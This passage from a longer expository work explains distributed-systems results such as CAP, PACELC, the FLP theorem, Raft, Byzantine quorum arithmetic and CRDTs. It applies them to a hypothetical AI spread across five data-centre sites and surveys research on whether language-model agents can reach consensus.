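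Kleppmann also objects to people using the theorem to sort databases into "consistent" and "available" ones, because many are neither. A replicated database usually has one leader, which accepts all the changes, and several followers, which copy them. A user who can reach only a follower can't change anything, so the system is not available in the theorem's sense. If users may also read from followers, which tend to lag slightly behind, it isn't linearizable either. ZooKeeper, a widely used program for coordinating groups of machines, is also neither linearizable nor available with its default settings. Each machine answers reads from its own copy, which may be stale, and changes need the approval of a majority, which a machine on the smaller side of a partition can't get. Kleppmann still thinks highly of the guarantees that ZooKeeper does give.

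A singleton's sites could likewise be neither linearizable nor available by the strict definitions and still work well nearly all the time. The theorem rules out one combination of guarantees and doesn't measure how well a system works. Many useful designs guarantee less, including some with weaker forms of consistency that survive a partition.

### The cost of consistency when every link works

The CAP theorem applies only when messages are lost or may be delayed without limit. The computer scientist Daniel Abadi argued that another trade-off is at least as important because it is always present. He called his formulation PACELC, pronounced "pass-elk". If there is a partition (P), a system must trade availability (A) against consistency (C); else (E), it must trade latency (L), the time an operation takes, against consistency (C).

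Golab (2018), in *Proving PACELC*, gave this idea a formal proof, using a bound that he traces back to Sandberg and Lipton (1988), in *PRAM*. (This is Jonathan Sandberg, a different person from the Sandberg who wrote about planet-sized computers.) Let r be the longest time that a read can take, w the longest time that a write can take, and d the shortest time in which a message can get from one site to the other. In a linearizable system,

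r + w ≥ d

To see why, suppose that Virginia begins a write at time zero and finishes it at time w. Singapore begins a read immediately afterwards and finishes it at time w + r. If w + r is less than d, even a message that Virginia sent at time zero is still on its way when Singapore answers. Singapore has the same evidence as if there had been no write, so it returns the old value, although the write has finished. This is the argument from the five sites again, with a message in transit instead of a broken link. A dead link is one whose delay is longer than any read and write could take, and Golab makes the connection exact by deriving the CAP theorem from the delay bound.

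Virginia and Singapore are about 15,500 km apart, so a signal through a straight fibre would take about 78 milliseconds. The time for a read plus the time for a write must therefore total at least 78 milliseconds, however good the software is. For a mind running a million times faster than a human, that is nearly 22 hours of subjective time.

Designers have some choice in how to divide the delay between reads and writes. If messages always take exactly d, reads can be instantaneous. Virginia sends the new value to every site, waits for a time d, then updates its own copy and confirms the write. Every other site updates when the message arrives, so all the copies change at the same moment. The reverse arrangement has instant writes and slow reads. An AI might use instant reads for rules that its sites consult constantly and rarely change, such as the soybean ban.

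In real networks, messages may go astray, so practical systems wait for acknowledgements instead of relying on timing. Golab notes that this takes a full round trip, or about 155 milliseconds between Virginia and Singapore. Variable delays also prevent both reads and writes from being instantaneous. Kleppmann cites results showing that if the delay can vary by an amount u, the worst-case times for reads and writes must each be at least u/2. If messages from Virginia take between 78 and 278 milliseconds, u is 200 milliseconds, and the minimum worst-case time for each operation is 100 milliseconds.

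A site can work on thousands of other tasks during these waits. The waits matter most when each step depends on the one before. If Virginia and Singapore take turns revising a single plan, and each revision has to take account of the last, they can make at most about 13 revisions a second, however fast either site thinks.

Sandberg and Lipton responded to the problem by giving up some consistency. They proposed a computer memory system that can reach an inconsistent state, and reported that it was simpler, faster and cheaper than existing systems. They also reported that standard programming techniques could avoid any effects of the inconsistency. Many designers of large web services later made a similar choice. So even without partitions, an AI with distant sites would have a strong reason to let them work from slightly stale data whenever it could.

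### Which of an AI's questions the theorem covers

The theorem is about a single stored value that several sites can read and change, so it applies when a site requests the latest value of something that can change elsewhere. Much of an intelligent system's work doesn't involve such requests. A site that is designing a bridge or translating a treaty mostly uses information it already has, and no message from Virginia would alter the result. The table sorts some of the questions that might come up in Singapore during the partition.

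| What Singapore needs to know | Can the answer change elsewhere? | Will an old answer do? |
|---|---|---|
| The value of π, or a final goal that nobody can change | No | Yes, it never goes out of date |
| The berth schedule that only Singapore may edit | No | Singapore always has the latest version |
| How far the crop disease has spread in Brazil | Yes | Usually |
| Whether ships may load Brazilian soybeans | Yes | It depends on the harm a banned cargo could do |
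| How much is left in the reserve fund | Yes | Not when the fund is nearly empty |
| Whether another site has promised the salvage ship | Yes | No |
| Whether another site has cancelled an order | Yes | No |

The last row may be the most troublesome for an AI. Suppose Virginia orders Singapore to close a dam at noon, the link fails, and at eleven Virginia learns that people are working below the dam. Cancellations are rare, so Singapore normally hears nothing more before noon and closes the dam. This time it also hears nothing more. The only difference it can see is the broken link, which is no evidence of a cancellation.

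Singapore could avoid claiming that it has the latest value by telling the shipping agent that loading was allowed at 14:05 and that it has since lost contact with Virginia. Singapore can always give this kind of answer truthfully. Human organisations deal with old information this way all the time, and an AI that tracks how old its beliefs are will make fewer mistakes than one that doesn't. But the answer doesn't establish whether loading is still allowed, and the agent must still decide whether to load the soybeans and let the ship leave or keep it in port, even if the AI is unsure whether there is a ban.

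### Why greater intelligence does not escape the proof

The proof does not depend on how intelligent the sites are. Gilbert and Lynch place no limit on how much computation a site may do before it answers, and in their version with clocks they assume this computation takes no time. The proof requires only that a site with the same program and the same evidence respond in the same way. A more intelligent Singapore would draw better conclusions from its evidence, but they would be the same whether or not Virginia had recorded the ban.

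Intelligence does improve the odds. Singapore might work out from the season, the weather and past outbreaks that the chance of a new ban on any given day is only one in a thousand. If it answers "allowed", it will be right 99.9% of the time, which may be good enough for soybeans but may not be for the dam. And if the AI handles a million such questions a day, it will still get about a thousand of them wrong.

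The proof also assumes that both histories are possible, so it doesn't cover a decision that Singapore could predict with certainty. But few decisions are that predictable when Virginia is responding to news that Singapore hasn't heard. A superintelligence could make fewer decisions depend on such news, but an AI that ignored it altogether would govern badly.

Its best option may be to get the missing information by other routes. A rise in soybean prices, a change in ship movements or a remark on local radio could all be evidence of a ban in the west, and a very capable mind might learn far more from such traces than people can. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because if a trace of Virginia's decision reaches Singapore, the two sites are still in contact through a slow and noisy channel, and the partition is not complete. The delay bound applies to that channel too, and Singapore could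 seldom be sure that it had read the traces correctly.

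## Reaching one decision: consensus and majority rule

The soybean rule was a single record that one site changed and another read. The salvage ship is a harder case, because Ireland wants to send it to Kenya and Singapore wants to send it to Indonesia, and the AI needs one answer that every site will act on. Computer scientists call this the consensus problem. Each site starts with a proposal, and the sites exchange messages until they settle on one value. Gilbert and Lynch list three requirements for a solution:

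- **Agreement:** no two sites decide on different values.
- **Validity:** the chosen value is one that some site proposed.
- **Termination:** every site that keeps working eventually decides.

Any two of agreement, validity and termination are easy to achieve without the third. If each site adopts its own proposal, the sites always finish, but they may disagree. If every site is programmed to answer "Kenya", they agree at once, even when nobody proposed Kenya. Sites that never decide satisfy agreement and validity, but not termination. Agreement and validity are safety properties and termination is a liveness property, so consensus is another case where safety and liveness can conflict.

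### The Fischer–Lynch–Paterson theorem

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no program can guarantee all three properties if messages can take any length of time and even one site might stop working. This holds even if there are no partitions, the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, and no site sends false messages. The sites have no clocks they could use for timeouts, so they can't tell a site that has stopped from one that is very slow. The proof allows each site unlimited memory and any amount of computation between messages, so, like the CAP theorem, it covers a superintelligence.

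In the proof, an adversary chooses the order in which messages arrive. A situation is open if the sites could still decide on either Kenya or Indonesia, depending on that order.

1. **Some starting point is open.** If all five sites propose Kenya, they must choose Kenya, and likewise for Indonesia. Now change the proposals from Kenya to Indonesia one site at a time. If no starting point were open, the outcome would have to flip at some step, say when only Sydney's proposal changes. But Sydney might have stopped before it sent anything. The other four sites would then have to decide without it, and they would have the same information before and after the change, so they would make the same decision. The outcome can't have flipped, which is a contradiction.
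2. **The adversary can deliver any waiting message and keep the situation open.** Take a message that is on its way to Sydney. If the adversary could not keep things open, there would be a moment when delivering this message at once leads to Kenya, while delivering one particular other message just before it leads to Indonesia (or the reverse). If the other message is for a different site, the order of the two deliveries makes no difference, so they can't lead to different outcomes. If it is also for Sydney, the two histories differ only in what has happened inside Sydney. Sydney might stop at that moment, and the others would have to reach a decision that fits both histories, which is impossible.
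3. **The adversary repeats this forever.** It goes through the sites in turn and delivers each one's oldest message at a moment that leaves the situation open. Every message arrives and every site keeps working, but the sites never decide.

No site fails in this endless run. The sites can't finish because any program that tolerates a stopped site must sometimes be able to continue without waiting for every site, and the adversary exploits this.

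The 1985 theorem resembles the CAP theorem, but neither implies the other, as Gilbert and Lynch point out. The CAP theorem is about reading and writing a record when the network loses messages, while the 1985 theorem is about choosing a value when it loses none. Consensus is the harder task, because if every message arrives and only a minority of the sites can crash, the sites can keep a record that is both linearizable and available but still can't guarantee consensus.

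The two theorems also differ in whether random choices help. Coin flips can help the sites reach consensus, because an adversary can't plan around flips that haven't happened yet, but they don't help Singapore guess whether Virginia has recorded a ban. Fischer and colleagues suggest requiring termination only with probability 1, so that an endless run is still possible but has probability zero. Other researchers soon made progress in that direction.

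Designers could also settle for less agreement. Gilbert and Lynch describe a series of results on how many different decisions a system must allow if it has to finish. If up to f sites may crash, the sites can limit the number of different decisions to f + 1, but they can't guarantee fewer. With two possible crashes among the five sites, the sites could choose up to three destinations for one ship.

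### How working systems cope

The theorem proves that an endless run is possible, but not how likely one is. A real network has no adversary with perfect control of every delay. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result did not rule out practical solutions to such problems, and they called for models with more realistic assumptions about timing.

*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) studies networks in which messages have a maximum delay that nobody knows in advance, or in which a known maximum holds only from some unknown moment on. On such a partially synchronous network, sites can preserve agreement and validity at all times and reach a decision once messages start to arrive promptly. The paper proves that this is possible only if fewer than half of the sites can crash, so five sites can tolerate two crashes.

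The good period can be short. In a result that Gilbert and Lynch cite, the sites need f + 2 rounds of timely messages to agree if up to f of them may crash. Five sites, of which two may crash, therefore need four rounds. If each round takes 200 milliseconds, the good period has to last only 0.8 seconds.

Most consensus systems in use make this compromise. They never give conflicting answers, but they may give no answer while the network is delaying or losing messages. An attacker who can only delay or block messages can therefore stop a planetary AI from making joint decisions, but can't trick it into making contradictory ones.

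### One decision on five sites

For many years the standard solution was Paxos, an algorithm by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport that is notoriously hard to understand. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduced an alternative called Raft. Of 43 students tested on both algorithms, 33 scored higher on the questions about Raft. In Raft, the sites keep identical numbered logs of decisions and carry them out in order. The salvage ship would go through the following steps.

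1. **Electing a leader.** A leader regularly sends short messages, called heartbeats, to show that it is still working. When Virginia has received none for a while, it starts a new term, votes for itself and asks the other sites for their votes. Terms are numbered, and each site has one vote per term. Ireland and São Paulo vote for Virginia, which now has three votes out of five and becomes leader.
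2. **Proposing.** Ireland passes on a request to send the ship to Kenya. Virginia writes it into its own log, say as entry 112, and sends the entry to the other four sites.
3. **Collecting approvals.** Each site that receives the entry stores it and replies. Once two replies have come back, three sites have the entry, including Virginia.
4. **Committing.** Virginia now treats the decision as final, promises the ship to Kenya and tells the others that they can act on entry 112 too.

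If Singapore's request to send the ship to Indonesia reaches Virginia a moment later, it becomes entry 113. Every site carries out entry 112 before entry 113, so every site finds that the ship is taken and refuses the second request.

A quorum is a group of sites large enough to decide for the whole AI, here any three of the five. Any two quorums share at least one site, because 3 + 3 is more than 5. In general, two groups of q sites out of n share at least 2q − n sites.

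Raft relies largely on this overlap. Two sites can't both win an election in the same term, because their majorities would share at least one site, which would have to vote twice. The overlap also preserves committed entries when the leader changes. If Virginia is destroyed after committing entry 112, the next leader will need three votes, and at least one must come from a site that has stored the entry. A site won't vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own, so the new leader must also have entry 112. The promise to Kenya therefore survives the loss of any two sites.

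### What happens when the link fails

When Singapore and Sydney lose contact with the other three sites, the western group still has a quorum. If Virginia is the leader, it carries on as before without having to detect the partition, since it only has to count approvals. Sydney stops receiving heartbeats and stands for election, but it can get at most two votes, however often it tries.

The situation is harder if Singapore was the leader when the link failed. Singapore continues to accept requests, and Sydney approves them, but they never get the third approval they need. Meanwhile, the western sites elect a new leader. For a while, two sites act as leader, but only the western one can commit anything. When the link returns, Singapore receives a message with a higher term number, steps down and replaces its uncommitted entries with those of the new leader. This does no damage as long as Singapore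 has not acted on those entries. Singapore must also not use its own log to answer questions about the latest decisions unless it first checks with a majority that it is still the leader, or holds time-limited authority that has not expired.

In the day-long partition from the earlier example, the AI no longer promises the ship twice or overspends its reserve fund, because only the western group can approve anything. But the port in Indonesia has to wait a day for an answer. It would have to wait even if nobody in the west wanted the ship, because Singapore can't find that out.

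The side with fewer sites has to wait, however important its work is. Three of the five sites are around the Atlantic, so a break between them and the other two always stops Singapore and Sydney, even if the emergency is in Asia. Wherever the designers put the sites, some region could end up in the minority. If the network splits into groups of two, two and one, no group has a quorum and the whole AI stops making joint decisions. A sixth site wouldn't help much, because a quorum would then be four, and a split into two groups of three would stop both.

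Under Raft, Singapore and Sydney can't make themselves a quorum by voting to reduce the AI to two sites. A change of membership needs a majority of the old members as well as a majority of the new ones, because otherwise two groups could each count as a majority under different membership lists. The two sites could still ignore the protocol and set up on their own, but they would be seceding without a decision by the AI as a whole.

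### Timeouts and identical copies

Raft relies on timing to make progress, but not to keep its logs consistent. The election timeout is how long a site waits for a heartbeat before it stands for election. Ongaro and Ousterhout recommend making it about ten times as long as a typical exchange of messages. They expect timeouts of 10 to 500 milliseconds in a single data centre, where an exchange takes 0.5 to 20 milliseconds.

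A planetary AI would have to wait longer. A round trip between opposite sides of the Earth takes about 200 milliseconds by fibre, which suggests a timeout of about two seconds. If the leader failed, the other sites could not make joint decisions for roughly that long.

The sites also shouldn't all wait the same length of time before standing for election. If they did, they would all stand at once and each vote for itself, so none would win, and the same thing could happen at the next attempt. In Ongaro and Ousterhout's tests on five servers, elections with identical timeouts consistently took more than ten seconds. Adding a random delay of up to 5 milliseconds to each timeout reduced the median time without a leader to 287 milliseconds.

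This is a mild, practical version of the endless run in the 1985 theorem, and it seems especially relevant to an AI made of identical copies. The copies might well agree about which plan is best, but thinking alike can make it harder for them to take different roles. A simple remedy is for each site to draw a random number.

### How many decisions per second

Delay also limits how many joint decisions distant sites can make each second. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) calculates this limit for databases in Amazon's cloud from measured network delays. Between Virginia and Oregon, a commit takes 83 milliseconds, which allows about 12 commits a second. Across eight regions, including all five in the example, the limit is slightly over 2 a second.

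These figures are for a procedure in which every participant has to approve. Majority rule can be quicker, because the leader doesn't have to wait for the slowest sites. If Virginia leads, it needs replies only from Ireland and São Paulo. A round trip to São Paulo, the farther of the two, would take about 77 milliseconds through a straight fibre, so Virginia could commit about 13 decisions a second, one after another. If Singapore leads, it needs replies from Sydney and the nearest Atlantic site, Ireland, and the rate drops to about 9 a second. Real cables are longer, so the actual rates would be lower.

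Two decisions a second adds up to more than 60 million a year. That is far more than any government makes at its highest level, though it would seem slow to a very fast mind.

The limit applies only to decisions that conflict and that the sites make one at a time. Two operations conflict if they involve the same item and at least one changes it. Two payments from the reserve fund conflict, but a payment from the fund and a change to the berth schedule in Singapore don't. Most of an AI's thinking involves no joint decision, so the limit on commits doesn't slow it down. In a test by Bailis and colleagues on eight servers, transactions that changed a single item ran at over 12 million a second without coordination and about 1.1 million with it. For transactions spread across several servers, coordination reduced the rate more than a thousandfold.

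Even decisions that conflict can often share a message. If a million requests to spend from the fund arrive at Virginia within a few milliseconds, it can put them in order, check them against the balance and send them out as one batch. The other sites then approve a million decisions in a single round trip. Batching doesn't help when each decision depends on the result of the one before, as when two sites take turns revising a plan. Bailis and colleagues put the limit for decisions made one at a time within one building at between a few hundred and a few hundred thousand a second.

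### Sites that lie

Raft assumes that a failed site simply stops. A site that an attacker has taken over, or whose memory has been corrupted, might vote twice or send conflicting messages to Virginia and Singapore. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals trying to agree on a battle plan by messenger when some of them may be traitors. The paper proves that with only unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal.

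A quorum of three is too small if one of the five sites may be a traitor. Suppose attackers control Ireland, and the network fails so that Ireland can still reach every site but Virginia and São Paulo can't reach Singapore and Sydney. Ireland tells Virginia and São Paulo that it approves sending the ship to Kenya, and tells Singapore and Sydney that it approves sending it to Indonesia. Each group now counts three approvals and promises the ship to a different country, which is possible because the only site in both quorums is the traitor.

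Two conditions determine the size of a safe quorum. Let n be the number of sites, f the largest possible number of traitors and q the size of a quorum.

- Any two quorums must have at least one honest site in common. They share at least 2q − n sites, of which f may be traitors, so 2q − n ≥ f + 1.
- The honest sites must be able to decide even if all the traitors stay silent, so q ≤ n − f.

Replacing q in the first condition with its largest permitted value, n − f, gives 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, which simplifies to

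n ≥ 3f + 1

With five sites and one possible traitor, the first condition requires 2q ≥ 7, so a quorum must be at least four. The second condition allows at most four, so the quorum must be exactly four.

| Number of sites | Crashes tolerated | Quorum for that many crashes | Traitors tolerated | Quorum for that many traitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
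| 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 |

With a quorum of four, both sides of the partition must stop making joint decisions, because the western group has only three sites and the eastern group has two. Protecting the AI against a traitor inside has therefore made it easier for somebody outside to halt its joint decisions by cutting cables. More sites would help. With seven sites and at most one traitor, a quorum is five, so the AI could lose contact with two sites and still decide if the remaining five all cooperate.

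*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* proves that sites on a partially synchronous network still need n ≥ 3f + 1 even if they use digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The example suggests why, since Virginia and Singapore can't compare Ireland's signatures until the link returns. The signatures would then prove that Ireland had approved both destinations, but Virginia and Singapore would already have promised the ship to both.

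The arithmetic also depends on a realistic value of f. If all five sites run the same program, an attacker who breaks into one may be able to break into the rest the same way. All five would then be traitors, and no quorum would help. A singleton could reduce this risk by running different software at different sites, but it would be harder to be sure that they all behave alike.

### Can today's AI agents reach consensus?

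Several research groups have tested whether AI agents built on language models can reach consensus just by talking. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a starting number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of the starting numbers within 50 rounds. The agents had no reason to prefer any number. Every agent could message all the others, and the messages arrived in every round.

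Only 41.6% of 600 runs without traitors ended in valid agreement. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%. Most failures were timeouts, in which the agents kept talking until the rounds ran out. They seldom settled on a wrong value. With the larger of the two models, agents succeeded in 75.4% of traitor-free runs when the instructions didn't mention possible traitors and in 59.1% when they did. Success was rarer still when the researchers added real traitors, even though these traitors had to send the same message to everyone.

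The 1985 theorem doesn't explain these failures, because it applies only when messages can take any length of time. Here, a few lines of ordinary code would have succeeded every time by having each agent send its number to all the others and then having them all choose the smallest.

The models were also small. Berdoz and colleagues used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and the larger one succeeded in 67.4% of runs against 15.8% for the smaller. Stronger models have done better on similar tasks. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to agree on 0 or 1 when each could talk only to its neighbours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99% of the time. However, choosing between two values is easier than choosing among up to sixteen. Success rates also fell as networks grew, and with 100 agents the older Gemini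 2.0 Flash almost always failed.

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, 2024) found that agents practically never agree spontaneously above a critical group size, which grows exponentially with a model's language ability. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), a later analysis of this work, attributes the limit to perception. The models have trouble telling which side is ahead when a long list of opinions contains only a slight majority, whereas ordinary software can count the list exactly.

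More recent models still give mixed results. Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, gave each of four agents a different fact about the following week and had them estimate how many workers a business would need. A run succeeded if the group's answer was accurate and its members agreed to within one worker for each role. When the agents could read each other's explanations, Claude Opus 5.5 and all three GPT-5.6 models succeeded in all 40 runs. When they saw only each other's numbers, the GPT-5.6 models never succeeded and Opus succeeded in 8 runs. In a harder task, six agents had to notice that two facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled. With explanations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in all 40 runs, but no GPT-5.6 model succeeded in more than 5. Gao never asked the agents to agree, so the experiment tested whether agents converge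 when they share information, not whether they can reach consensus in the strict sense.

Strong models also differ in whether they coordinate without being told to. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports that, when given a shared memory, GPT-6 Astra coordinated in 50 of 50 trials and Claude Sonnet 5 in 2 of 50.

### Agents with a protocol

Agents can reach consensus by running a proven protocol as ordinary software instead of by conversation. They can use their intelligence to decide what to propose. Ongaro and Ousterhout's implementation of Raft, one such protocol, took about 2,000 lines of code, so a superintelligence would have no trouble running it.

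Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, showed that a simple software filter can make agreement much more likely. They asked 15 honest agents, running the small model Llama-3.2-3B, to agree on a number while traitors tried to prevent it. The agents often failed even when there were few enough traitors for a suitable algorithm to guarantee success. The researchers then added the filter, which removed the highest and lowest proposals before each agent saw them, dropping as many from each end as there were traitors. Nearly every run then succeeded, and in one comparison with two traitors, the success rate rose from 10% to 100%. The traitors pushed towards extreme numbers, which made their proposals easier to filter out, and Anand and Pappas note that subtler traitors could evade the filter.

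Some results seem to show intelligent agents beating the Byzantine limit, but on questions that an honest agent can work out for itself. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, found that groups of seven agents could still answer most of a set of ten school mathematics questions correctly when six of the agents were malicious. Singapore can't work out by calculation whether the west has already promised the ship to Kenya. Zheng and colleagues also developed a method that gives more weight to confident agents. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) objects that the method relies on agents to report their own confidence, which a malicious agent could lie about.

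A protocol for thinking agents also has to handle changes of mind. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three agents who answer a mathematics question with 17, 17 and 13. After they read each other's reasoning, one agent switches from 17 to 13, the correct answer, which then has the majority. A system that had committed to the first majority would have settled on the wrong answer. The paper therefore proposes a protocol in which a leader runs the rounds of discussion and accepts an answer only once support for it has remained stable.

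A singleton would probably need to separate beliefs from commitments in much the same way. Its sites should be free to revise their beliefs about where the ship would do the most good. But once entry 112 is committed, a site that comes to prefer Indonesia should keep acting on the promise to Kenya until a quorum approves a new entry that cancels it. The log should also record the decision, not just the question of where to send the ship, because two copies of a model can answer the same question differently.

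## Letting copies diverge and merging them later

Under majority rule, Singapore and Sydney must wait until the day-long partition ends. The AI could instead let all five sites keep accepting updates and merge their states when the link returns. Many large web services work this way, and it suits much of what an AI would store. The difficulty is deciding how to merge updates that two sites made independently.

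### How little eventual consistency promises

Such systems usually guarantee eventual consistency. *Eventual Consistency Today* (Bailis and Ghodsi, 2013) defines it informally: if nobody makes further updates to an item, all reads of that item will eventually return the same value. In *Don't Get Stuck in the CON Game (V3)*, Helland credits Doug Terry with coining the term in a 1995 paper on a storage system called Bayou, and adds that people now more often call the property convergence.

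The definition of eventual consistency sets no deadline and doesn't restrict what users may read before the replicas agree. Bailis and Ghodsi point out that a database that returns 42 for every read is eventually consistent, even if nobody ever stored a 42. Amazon's Werner Vogels preferred a version in which all reads eventually return the last updated value. That excludes the 42 database but still permits any answer in the meantime. Eventual consistency therefore guarantees liveness but not safety.

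The condition that updates stop is also awkward for an AI that runs a planet, because its updates will never stop. A stricter version, strong eventual consistency, drops the condition and requires any two sites that have received the same updates, in any order, to have the same state.

Real systems usually do much better than the definition requires. Bailis and Ghodsi's models predicted that 99.9% of reads from LinkedIn's data stores would be up to date within 13.6 milliseconds of a write. For Yammer, a social network for companies, the figure was 202 milliseconds. A study they cite found delays of up to 12 seconds in Amazon's S3 storage service. But these figures are more than ten years old, and the predictions assume that nothing has failed. During a partition, the replicas can disagree until the link is restored and they have caught up.

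### Telling stale states from divergent ones

When the link returns, the sites have to work out which updates each is missing. Clock times aren't enough. If Virginia's replica last changed at 15:00 and Singapore's at 14:00, Singapore might be an hour behind, or it might have an update that Virginia has never seen.

*Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) introduced a better way to order events, a relation called "happened before". It has three rules:

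1. If two events occur at the same site, the earlier one happened before the later one.
2. The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
3. If A happened before B, and B happened before C, then A happened before C.

Two events are concurrent if neither "happened before" the other, meaning that neither could have influenced the other through the system, even if they are hours apart. If Ireland promises the salvage ship to Kenya at 10:00 and Singapore promises it to Indonesia at 17:00, and no chain of messages connects the two promises, they are concurrent. Lamport warned that users may perceive a different order from the one the system computes, because they can also communicate outside it. For example, someone in Dublin might phone Jakarta with the news about the ship before Singapore makes its promise.

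Lamport called a system distributed if the delay of a message is not negligible compared with the time between events in a single process. By that standard, a machine that completes a step every nanosecond is distributed even if it spans only one building, because a signal takes hundreds of nanoseconds to cross the building.

Sites can apply the relation to their replicas by using a version vector, a list with one number for each site. Each number counts how many of that site's updates the replica includes. (According to the website Papers We Love, later researchers, including Fidge and Mattern, developed the closely related vector clocks from Lamport's work.) In the table, the numbers are for Virginia, Ireland, São Paulo, Singapore and Sydney, in that order.

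| Event | Western replicas | Eastern replicas | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link fails | (6,4,3,5,2) | (6,4,3,5,2) | Identical |
| São Paulo records the crop disease | (6,4,4,5,2) | (6,4,3,5,2) | The east is stale |
| Singapore promises the ship | (6,4,4,5,2) | (6,4,3,6,2) | The two have diverged |
| The link returns and the sites merge | (6,4,4,6,2) | (6,4,4,6,2) | Identical |

A state is stale compared with another if none of its numbers is larger and at least one is smaller. If each state has a number larger than its counterpart in the other, the states have diverged.

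The sites can't make this comparison until they are back in contact, so version vectors don't help Singapore during the partition. They also don't show whether two updates conflict. The crop report and the promise of the ship make the states diverge, but the merged state can keep both. The method fails if two sites count their updates under the same entry. If the AI cloned its Singapore site and both copies kept using Singapore's entry, each could record a different seventh update, and the vectors would match even though the states differed. An AI that copies itself freely would have to give every copy its own entry.

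### Merges that give every site the same result

A conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, stores data so that replicas can always merge automatically and reach the same result. This requires the merge to be commutative, associative and idempotent. Commutative means that merging A with B gives the same result as merging B with A. Associative means that merging A and B first and then adding C gives the same result as merging B and C first and then adding A. Idempotent means that merging the same state again changes nothing. Replicas therefore reach the same result even when a damaged network delivers messages out of order, in irregular batches or more than once.

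Suppose the AI counts the ships it has inspected for the crop disease. The count is zero when the link fails, and then the western sites inspect two ships and the eastern sites inspect three. If each side stores a single number, the western count is 2 and the eastern count is 3 when the link returns. Keeping the larger number gives 3, which is too low. Adding them gives the correct total of 5, but if the eastern message arrives twice, the total becomes 8.

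A CRDT counter stores a separate entry for each side. The west holds (2,0) and the east holds (0,3). To merge them, a site takes the larger value in each position, which gives (2,3), for a total of 5. If the eastern message arrives again, the result is still (2,3). This works because only the west raises the first entry and nobody lowers it, so the larger of two values is always the more recent. For a quantity that can also fall, designers can keep a second counter for the decreases and subtract it from the first.

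The sites can send either their whole state or only the changes. The *WP2 report* from SyncFree, a research project on CRDTs, explains that sending only the changes uses considerably less bandwidth. But the network software then has to deliver every update reliably and in an order that preserves cause and effect.

Sites can pool their observations, but deletions are harder to merge. If the west removes a false report and then merges with the east, the merge restores the report from the east's copy. Designers can prevent this by recording the deletion as an update, but they still have to decide what happens when one side deletes an item that the other is editing.

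Beliefs merge less well than the observations behind them. Suppose three sites put the chance of a famine at 20%, 40% and 80%. Averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives 55%, but starting with the last two gives 40%. If sites instead treat each other's beliefs as independent evidence, a single report that reached two sites counts twice. It is sounder to merge the observations and have each site recompute its beliefs from the combined collection. Sites with the same observations and the same deterministic program will then have the same beliefs.

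That design may not suit an AI that learns by adjusting its neural network's weights as it works. The weights blend many lessons without a separate record of each, so it is hard to tell which lessons two sites have in common. Goals that the sites can revise may be at least as hard to merge.

### Last write wins

A cruder method is to attach a time to every update and, when two updates conflict, keep the later one. Engineers call this rule "last write wins". If Ireland promised the ship to Kenya at 14:05 and Singapore promised it to Indonesia at 14:07, every site will end up with a record that assigns the ship to Indonesia. The sites agree, but they have discarded the promise to Kenya. People there are still waiting for a ship, and the AI might not even know that it broke its promise to them.

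The later time may also be wrong. If Singapore's clock runs ten minutes fast, its updates will replace some that were actually made later elsewhere.

Last write wins is commutative, associative and idempotent if it has a fixed rule for breaking ties. So those properties guarantee that the sites will agree, but not that they will keep everything that matters. For the inspection counts, last write wins would leave either 2 or 3, depending on which side inspected a ship most recently.

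Alternatively, the AI can store both values and use version vectors to mark them as concurrent. Computer scientists call such a record a multi-valued register. The AI then has to settle the conflict some other way, but it at least knows the conflict exists.

### The strongest guarantee that survives a partition

Eventual consistency lets updates appear in any order, which can do harm even when no updates conflict. Suppose the copy in Virginia withdraws a contractor's access to a folder and then puts a port's security plans in it. If the copy in Sydney receives the second update first, the contractor can read the plans there.

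Causal consistency prevents this. A site reveals an update only after it has received every update that happened before it, so Sydney would hold back the plans until it had withdrawn the contractor's access. Concurrent updates can still appear in different orders at different sites. Each site can answer without consulting another, so Singapore can keep working during a partition from a copy that is old but coherent.

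Jepsen, a project that tests databases, sets out the condition that users have to stay with the same server. If a shipping agent learns of the soybean ban from Virginia and then asks Singapore, which hasn't yet received that news, Singapore can't give an answer consistent with what the agent already knows, so it would have to refuse or wait.

Bailis and Ghodsi report that Eiger, a storage system that provides causal consistency, added less than 7% overhead to one of Facebook's workloads. The overhead might be higher for an AI, because the "happened before" relation treats every message a site has received as a possible influence on what it does next. If a site read a million messages before ordering a crane to move, the order would formally depend on all of them, and one missing message could delay it at another site. Designers could have each site list only the messages that actually influenced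 the decision, but an AI may not be able to tell which those were.

*Consistency, Availability, and Convergence* (Mahajan, Alvisi and Dahlin, 2011) proves that real-time causal consistency is the strongest guarantee a system can offer if it is always available, runs on an unreliable network and converges. Convergence here means roughly that sites that manage to exchange updates come to agree. Real-time causal consistency is only slightly stronger than causal consistency. It adds that if one update finished before another began, no site may put them in the reverse order.

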